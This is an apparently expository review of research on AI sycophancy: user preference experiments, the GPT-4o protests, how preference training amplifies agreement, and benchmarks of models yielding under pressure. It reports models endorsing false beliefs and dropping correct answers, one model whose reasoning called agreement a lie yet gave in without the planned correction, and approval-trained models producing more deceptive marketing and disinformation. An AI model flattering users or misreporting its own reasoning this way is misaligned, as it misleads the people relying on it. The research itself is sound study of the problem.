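An assistant may also do more harm when the user has to find the evidence against her own idea. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of a 1960 puzzle in which players try to discover a hidden rule. People tend to test only examples that fit their first guess, and Conlon and Schwardmann cite the 2026 study as evidence that AI may strengthen this habit. The inventor's decision about her kitchen tool is closer to this puzzle than to a tax calculation because she has to find the evidence herself. Flattery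 may make her less likely to try.

### A preferred level of validation

After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to rate how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5, and to say whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. For 1 percent of participants, the answer could determine which chatbot they got. The experiment also randomly assigned people to OpenAI's older GPT-4o or its newer GPT-5.2, so the effects of each difference between the chatbots can be compared.

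| | More sycophantic instead of ordinary | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

Participants liked the more sycophantic assistant slightly less on all three measures, although the evidence on reuse is weak. The choice of model mattered about three times as much. The ordinary assistant was flattering too, so these results don't show that people dislike flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing assistants may be close to users' "bliss point", economists' term for the amount of something beyond which a person would prefer less.

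A simple formula shows how a preferred level could produce both sets of results. Let v be the amount of validation an assistant gives, from 0 to 10, and let v* be the amount a user likes best. Suppose her satisfaction is

S = 100 − 2(v − v*)²,

and her preferred level is 6. An ordinary assistant at 6 scores 100, and a critical one at 1 scores only 50, so she strongly prefers the ordinary one, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A more flattering assistant at 7 scores 98, which is slightly worse, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's. If companies started at 2, they would gain by adding flattery until they reached 6, and they would then have no reason to go further.

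Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested both sides of this curve in one study. They compared four versions of the same OpenAI model: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one given no special instructions, and two told to flatter to different degrees. In an experiment where 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week, the accuracy-first version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering one. It also scored lower than the ordinary version for satisfaction (3.76 to 4.41) and trust (3.73 to 4.26). But participants did not rate either flattering version clearly higher than the ordinary one.

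In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled assistants and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering assistant was chosen by 54.6 percent, and the rest chose a neutral one or a challenging one. People who picked the flattering assistant tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. None of the three was an ordinary assistant, because the researchers had used a second model to remove validating language from the neutral one's answers.

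| Study | Versions compared | Which one users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Critical, or about as flattering as commercial models | Flattering |
| Rathje and colleagues | Disagreeable or flattering | Flattering |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Challenging, neutral or flattering | Flattering, by a majority |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first or ordinary | Ordinary |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary or more flattering | No clear difference |
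| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or more flattering | Ordinary, slightly |

All these results are consistent with people preferring a level of flattery near that of current assistants. They don't show how much of the preference is for agreement and how much is for kindness. Naveed and Fain told the accuracy-first version to remain respectful but did not hold its tone constant, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation. One-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. If that holds more widely, an assistant could give people much of what they enjoy without slanting the evidence.

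People can still prefer much more flattery than the evidence supports. Naveed and Fain also tested the four versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 percent and the most flattering one 8.7 percent. The people in the experiment never saw these questions, so they didn't knowingly choose the less reliable assistant, but a company that relied on their ratings would have chosen it.

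To test whether companies are making their models more flattering, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading products of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant, and all were less sycophantic than its more flattering one. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. This pattern is consistent with companies having raised flattery to the level users like and then stopped, although a few early models are weak evidence that they raised it.

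The survey covers only the first reply to questions about economic decisions, so it can't rule out a trend in long conversations about subjects like someone's marriage, where flattery may be more welcome. More than a quarter of the replies contained no arguments on either side. Conlon and Schwardmann counted these as evenly balanced, which makes differences between models harder to see.

An average can also hide large differences between users. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating or stopped trusting the answers, and some tested the assistant by deliberately proposing bad ideas. Others wanted the affirmation, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma.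 The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so their sample is weak evidence of how common each view is.

Such differences matter because an assistant can treat each user differently. Suppose half of users prefer a flattery level of 3 and half prefer 9. Under the formula above, a company that must give everyone the same level does best at 6, where each user's satisfaction is 82. If it can tailor answers, giving each group its preferred level raises everyone's satisfaction to 100. Average flattery is still 6, so a survey of averages would show no trend, but half of users would receive much more flattery than before.

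### Approval before the consequences are known

Most of these preferences come from people who have just finished a conversation and haven't yet acted on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how users rated real conversations with Claude. They used an automated classifier to find conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand a moral judgement over to the AI, or act against their own values. Severe cases involving false beliefs, the most common kind, made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

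The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Among conversations with signs that harm had occurred, approval was much lower than average when users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, often to partners or relatives. But approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because most of them still held those beliefs.

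The inventor might likewise approve of encouraging advice at first and regret it later, but a company that collects ratings at the end of each conversation would record only her first opinion. Still, Sharma and colleagues' data can't show that users liked these conversations *because* of the risky content. Few people rate their conversations, each rating applies to the whole exchange, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

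In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering assistant became less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, rating them 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. The gap between their willingness to ask the AI for advice and to ask friends and family was also 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

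In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the flattering assistant led participants to expect that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

People with the flattering assistant spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, and were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. They felt better understood by the assistant as the weeks went on, but their other ratings of the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly. Three weeks of flattery didn't put people off it or clearly make them enjoy it more. Since the amount was fixed, the experiment can't show whether they would have come to want more.

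### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT without notice and discovered how attached some people had become to one of them, GPT-4o. An update that April had made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update. Within about a day of GPT-5's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would watch how much they used it (Willison, 2025). On 12 August he said that it was available to all paying users again, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal (Willison, 2025). *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that he also promised a warmer tone and more ways to customise ChatGPT.

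Many of the complaints were about lost affection. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. For *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts in Japanese and English from 8 and 9 August and found that users often described the model as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend.

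But people had other reasons to be angry. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* points out that many critics thought GPT-5 performed worse or resented losing their choice of model, and argues that Altman and GPT-5's supporters were too quick to attribute the complaints to emotional attachment. *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, objected that customer support had promised in writing in June that no existing model would disappear. Altman, in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

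The protests are therefore poor evidence of how many people want flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who didn't know which model they were using, preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. The experiment is also limited because participants spent only about three minutes on each economic problem and had no history with either model, whereas the protesters had often used GPT-4o for months. Most users may slightly prefer newer models while a minority is devoted to an old one, which would be consistent with both the protests and the experiment.

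A minority like that can have more influence than its size suggests. People who love a model's warmth may cancel their subscriptions if the model loses it, while people who would mildly prefer blunter answers have little reason to complain. Likewise, in the spatial model of a church that maximizes membership, the members who might leave determine how strict the church is.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and the protests started again. The first protests had kept the model available to paying users for another six months. Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman, who said that people's relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract concern.

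## How preference training amplifies a taste for agreement

People's taste for agreement affects an assistant through preference optimization, which moves a model toward the answers that raters choose. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes a model agree with false beliefs more often, and showed mathematically how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

### Early evidence

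Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained with human feedback tend to repeat users' opinions back to them. In their test, users describe themselves, including their views on politics, philosophy or language research, and then ask the model to choose between two answers to a related question. The model tends to choose the answer that matches the user's views.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more ordinary requests. The assistants praised the same poem or argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer,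 the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 fell by up to 27 percent.

To see whether raters encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, then used the labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

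### From a comparison to a reward

Even a preference that small can matter a great deal once training acts on it. Suppose the woman with the kitchen tool writes that people must want to buy it because she has a patent. She is wrong, because inventors can patent things nobody wants. Shapira and colleagues sort the possible answers with an agreement indicator, A, which is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects that belief, regardless of tone.

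The reward model gives each answer a reward, r, that explains raters' choices between pairs of answers, y and y′, as well as possible. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

Two answers with the same reward each win half the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time, its reward has to be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

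Training then balances this reward against the penalty for moving too far from the base model. The ideal solution gives each answer the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z,

where π₀(y) is its probability under the base model, β is the strength of the optimization, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. A weaker penalty means a higher β.

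### How 30 percent becomes 77 percent

The main theorem follows directly from this formula. If S₀ is the share of the base model's answers that agree with the false belief, and S is the share after training, then

S − S₀ = Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z.

The covariance, calculated over the base model's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have above-average weights. Training increases agreement if the covariance is positive and reduces it if the covariance is negative. When optimization is weak, agreement increases if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections.

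Suppose 30 percent of the base model's answers agree with the inventor that her patent proves demand, and each of these scores 0.405 higher than any correction. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.405, or about 1.5. The odds start at 30 to 70. At β = 1 they rise to 45 to 70, so about 39 percent of answers agree, and at β = 5 nearly 77 percent do. The table compares this case with a base model that hardly ever agrees, and with raters who prefer the correction 60 percent of the time.

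| β | Raters favour agreement, base model agrees 30% of the time | Raters favour agreement, base model agrees 1% of the time | Raters favour correction, base model agrees 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 39.1% | 1.5% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 2.2% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 96.1% | 36.8% | 0.7% |

The raters are the same in every row. Four in ten of them always prefer the correction, but at β = 10 the model almost never gives it. The last column shows that the same arithmetic would also amplify a taste for candour.

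A model that is confident about the facts changes little at first, because the change is proportional to S₀(1 − S₀), which is close to zero when S₀ is. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the problem. In this example, that is true only under moderate optimization, because the odds grow by 50% with each unit of β.

Picking the highest-scoring of N answers, a cheaper alternative to further training, has a similar effect, but it weights each answer by its rank among the base model's answers instead of the size of its reward. If every agreeing answer outranks every correction, the user gets a correction only when all N answers are corrections. In the inventor example, where 30 percent of the base model's answers agree, picking the best of four raises agreement to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 percent, about the same as with β = 5.

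The simple test compares average rewards, which can mislead when optimization is stronger. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are smooth and beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so clumsy that it wins only 1 percent of the time. The clumsy answers pull the average reward for agreement to 0.09 below that for corrections. But at β = 1 agreement still rises from 30 to about 37 percent, because training drops the clumsy flattery and keeps the smooth kind. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite, in which a few outstanding corrections earn such high rewards that strong optimization favours corrections even though weak optimization favours agreement.

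### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had prepared in 2023. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all the answers using three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

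Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then tested whether these gaps predicted behaviour. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had earned more, then had a reward model pick the best of N answers from a separate open model based on Llama 3. As N increased, the selected answers agreed with more false beliefs on the prompts where agreement had earned more, and with fewer on the prompts where correction had. The open model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

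However, correction earned the higher reward on most prompts, so these reward models don't generally score falsehoods higher, and on many questions stronger optimization would make an assistant more truthful. The instruction to support the user may also have produced a more encouraging style, which may have raised the reward more than the agreement did. Commercial reward models are often much larger and could behave differently.

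Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers adopted users' wrong suggestions less often than before. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback became more biased toward what users liked, and it repeated more of users' mistakes.

The reward model was least reliable on the hardest misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that supported them. The reward model usually rated a correction with an explanation above these sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters didn't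 hold the misconceptions themselves, so they were choosing the answer they found more convincing rather than defending their own beliefs.

### Which raters a company asks

The example's 60 percent is close to the figure in some real datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, measured how agreeable the winning and losing answers were in three datasets of human comparisons. One was the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, in which paid workers play the part of users. The other two were Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries to study how their values differ.

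The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The third excludes ties, and the last shows the result of applying the formula above to a base model that agrees 30 percent of the time.

| Dataset | More agreeable answer won | Less agreeable answer won | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties | Agreement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
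| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 58.9% | 72.2% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% | 41.4% |

A difference of about six points between groups of raters becomes about 30 points between the trained models. The last column is only an illustration, because it assumes that raters treat false beliefs like any others, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that they often don't. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers classed as invalid, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

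These results weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery, but preference training may still amplify agreement. If raters often prefer agreeable responses for good reasons, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward agreement in general. The study examined the data without training a model on them, so it can't show how often this happens.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Such a rater shares any misconception in the prompt and tends to favour the answer that repeats it. Nobody has tested this directly. Chatbot Arena's raters strongly favoured agreement on moral questions, which would fit the conjecture, but the three groups of raters also differed in their instructions and in the questions they saw.

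### Raters as a sampled congregation

Raters are like a sample of a congregation asked to compare sermons. If 60 percent preferred the comforting sermon, a preacher could satisfy everyone some of the time by giving it on 60 percent of Sundays. Preference training matches that proportion only at one particular strength. A base model that agrees with users half the time would agree 60 percent of the time at a training strength of β = 1, but 88 percent at β = 5. Stronger training therefore exaggerates the raters' average taste, and the minority's wishes have less and less effect on the answers.

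Preference training resembles Corbi and Sanches's model of the clergy, who want more members but dislike departing from the position they believe in. The penalty for moving away from the base model corresponds to the clergy's convictions. But the base model's position comes from the text it was trained on, not from a belief about what is right, so a strong penalty preserves any flattery already in the base model.

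The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe favours whatever view the user expresses, so it can favour opposite views in two conversations about the same subject. This has no counterpart in a sermon. The closest religious equivalent would be a priest who privately tells each side of a family quarrel that it is right. A model trained on this bias learns to agree with users rather than to promote a particular doctrine.

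Finally, raters judge an answer before anyone knows its consequences, whereas a real congregation lives with its church for years. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem. Regret or progress toward a goal may appear weeks later, and by then it is hard to tell which answer contributed to it. Developers therefore train on immediate approval, which they have in abundance.

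### Whether the habit starts earlier

Shapira and colleagues explain how preference training can amplify agreement, but only if the model already tends to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the origin of this tendency in three open model families whose developers had released a copy of the model after each stage of training. They tested whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it repeats the user's opinions (the test from 2022), and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after preference training. The "before" models had already been trained on examples of good answers.

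| Model | Abandons correct answers | Repeats opinions | Protects self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. The base models repeated users' opinions about 72 percent of the time, and training on examples raised this to between 80 and 92 percent.

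Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. For every model, the four datasets that produced it most strongly were collections of example answers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that those examples caused the behaviour.

The result is a serious objection to blaming mainly the raters, whose taste probably explains less of the sycophancy in these models than many researchers assumed. It is compatible with the theorem, which allows agreement to fall as well as rise. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and inferred that the earlier stages probably contributed.

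Preferences could still have had an indirect influence. Developers often use existing models to write the example answers for new ones, and if those older models had learned to please raters, the new model could learn the same habits from the examples. Yang and colleagues' models are also small, and their preference training used fixed sets of comparisons, whereas a company with a popular product can keep training on new reactions from its users.

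OLMo 3 repeated users' opinions 81.8 percent of the time after preference training and 93.5 percent after a final stage that rewarded checkable results, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems. That final stage shouldn't reward flattery, so the increase suggests that checkable rewards don't necessarily keep sycophancy from growing, although the evidence comes from one model on one test.

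### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of a company training on users' reactions is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, one of its two published accounts of the update, OpenAI says it meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, but "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

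OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down in ChatGPT, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that users' memory settings made the problem worse in some cases.

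The formula for the optimized model shows how this could happen. OpenAI has not published its numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the main signal rewards corrections 0.4 more than agreement, the thumbs signal rewards agreement 0.3 more than corrections, the base model agrees 30 percent of the time, and β is 5.

| Reward | Advantage of agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
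| Main signal only | −0.4 | 5% |
| Main signal at half its weight | −0.2 | 14% |
| Main signal plus thumbs | −0.1 | 21% |
| Main signal at half its weight, plus thumbs | +0.1 | 41% |

Training still reduces agreement below the base model's 30 percent when only one of the changes is made, but when both are made, the reward begins to favour agreement and further optimization increases it.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they weren't checking for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

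The trial with users was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs signal, which was whether people liked the answers. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in such a trial whether or not its advice is good.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's own Model Spec. That document describes how OpenAI's models should act and has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

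The episode shows that a company can train a model to do something its own rules forbid. It is less informative about the role of the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also complicates the idea that companies simply supply as much flattery as users want. Users in the trial seemed to like the model, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, partly because of the reactions of a much larger group.

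### Training for warmth

Flattery can also increase when a developer is trying to improve something else. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models to sound warmer and tested them on questions with known answers. The warmer models made more mistakes, and the increase was larger when the user's message stated a belief. In the statistical analysis, the combination of warmth training and a stated belief multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.25.

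Developers can separate warmth from agreement, as Cheng and colleagues did in their experiments on quarrels. But people who are being kind often avoid correcting each other, so a model that learns warmth from kind conversations may learn to avoid correcting people too.

Something similar can happen when another AI model acts as the rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude Opus wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite.

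After ten training steps, the copies trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the others. The gap was 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. For supportiveness, it reached almost 6 points. This is the gradual amplification the theorem describes, although the effect was modest and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the gap went in either direction.

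### How sycophantic the models of 2026 are

Recent models differ widely in how often they agree when they should object. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,300 messages designed to invite agreement. The share of answers that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent across models, so companies can evidently train a model that seldom does this on a test like this one. Adding a one-paragraph user profile before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and messages were artificial, so these figures don't measure how often real users receive such answers.

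Low scores on single replies may not last through a long argument. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a stubborn user who defended a mistaken belief with a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that contained a false assumption and 100 that relied on a stereotype. The table shows how often each assistant ended up asserting the user's view as its own.

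| Model | False assumption, within 5 turns | False assumption, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2 to 8 percent of questions that the model did not answer correctly even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which could have affected its own score, although a human who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 88. Few real users would argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights detect cars, so the final rates are more a measure of behavior under prolonged pressure than a prediction of ordinary use.

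In the traffic-light conversation, the simulated user insisted that the lights use weight sensors in the road, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on the twelfth turn. The reasoning it wrote before replying described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply contained no such note. Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of some models, and in 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analysed where those models gave in, the reasoning still contained the correct position. Many of these failures were therefore not due to ignorance. Of the user's tactics, emotional appeals were the most strongly associated with a weaker answer.

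Sycophancy depends on the subject as well as the pressure. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models and found that many were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest.

It is unclear whether the problem is growing. In the Russian magazine TechInsider, Vladimir Gubailovsky describes Stanford research that tracked known weaknesses of language models. He reports that almost half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first reported them, while the tendency to agree with users became stronger. Conlon and Schwardmann's narrower survey of first replies found no such recent trend.

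Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Part of the spirituality figure may reflect ordinary respect for a user's faith, which a classifier that looks for pushback could mistake for flattery. But users and raters also cannot easily check answers about relationships or spirituality, so their approval depends mostly on how an answer feels.

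## What rivalry between assistants does to their answers

Preference training can amplify a taste for agreement even without competition. Rivalry may strengthen this effect, because each company then needs its assistant to please users more than the others do. Conlon and Schwardmann found no recent rise in flattery across 102 models, but results from past models can't establish what would happen if companies trained much harder for approval.

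### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried such training on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They were told to stay truthful. Each task used 1,024 source texts, such as product descriptions, for training and another 1,024 for testing.

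For each training text, the model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different life stories, who commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the comments, which could teach it why a message had succeeded. The trained model then competed against the original on the test texts, and GPT-4o looked for false or harmful content.

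El and Zou report that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent increase in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The sales and engagement gains are percentage points above an even split, so the model with the 7.5 percent gain won 57.5 percent of its contests. The two sales figures come from different training runs, as the table shows.

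| Task and model | Trained on | Contests won | False content before | False content after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winning messages | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama | Winning messages and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | Winning messages and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama | Winning messages | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −14.7% |
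| Social media, Llama | Winning messages and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The percentages look dramatic partly because false content was rare at first. A 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing meant about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Qwen's disinformation rose more, by about 31 posts per thousand, but some of the errors were small. In one post, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the source article reported at least 78.

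Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more contests, so a model can gain approval without producing more falsehoods. Llama's posts started with far more false content than Qwen's, but the two models ended up with fairly similar amounts.

The results also depend on who the audience is. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by facts such as age, education and income. Deceptive marketing still rose, by an average of 18 percent, and populist rhetoric in campaign statements rose by 19 percent. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three of the four training runs.

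The gain in approval carried over to real people. Participants compared product descriptions from the original Llama and from the version trained with comments. In 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), they said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy, nearly the same as the 55.9 percent in the simulation. But the participants never received the products, so they had no chance to punish a false description.

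This experiment measures approval in general, not comfort. One trained model generated a claim that a watch case was made of silicone, although silicone wasn't in the product description. The claim may help sell the case, but it doesn't confirm anything the buyer already believed. The campaign statements come closer to measuring comfort, since a voter may enjoy hearing that her opponents are to blame.

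The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the number of competitors, because the model learned from contests between its own messages and no rival changed its behaviour in response. The results show what stronger training for approval can do. They apply to rivalry between assistants only if that rivalry leads companies to train that way.

### When a company wants to look reliable

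Rivalry could also produce flattery without anyone rewarding agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, start from the way companies advertise their models' best results, such as a score of 96 percent on graduate-level mathematics. A user with a question about her taxes or her business can't tell whether the model is as reliable on those subjects. The company competes for users who choose the assistant they believe is best, so it wants her to believe its model is the best.

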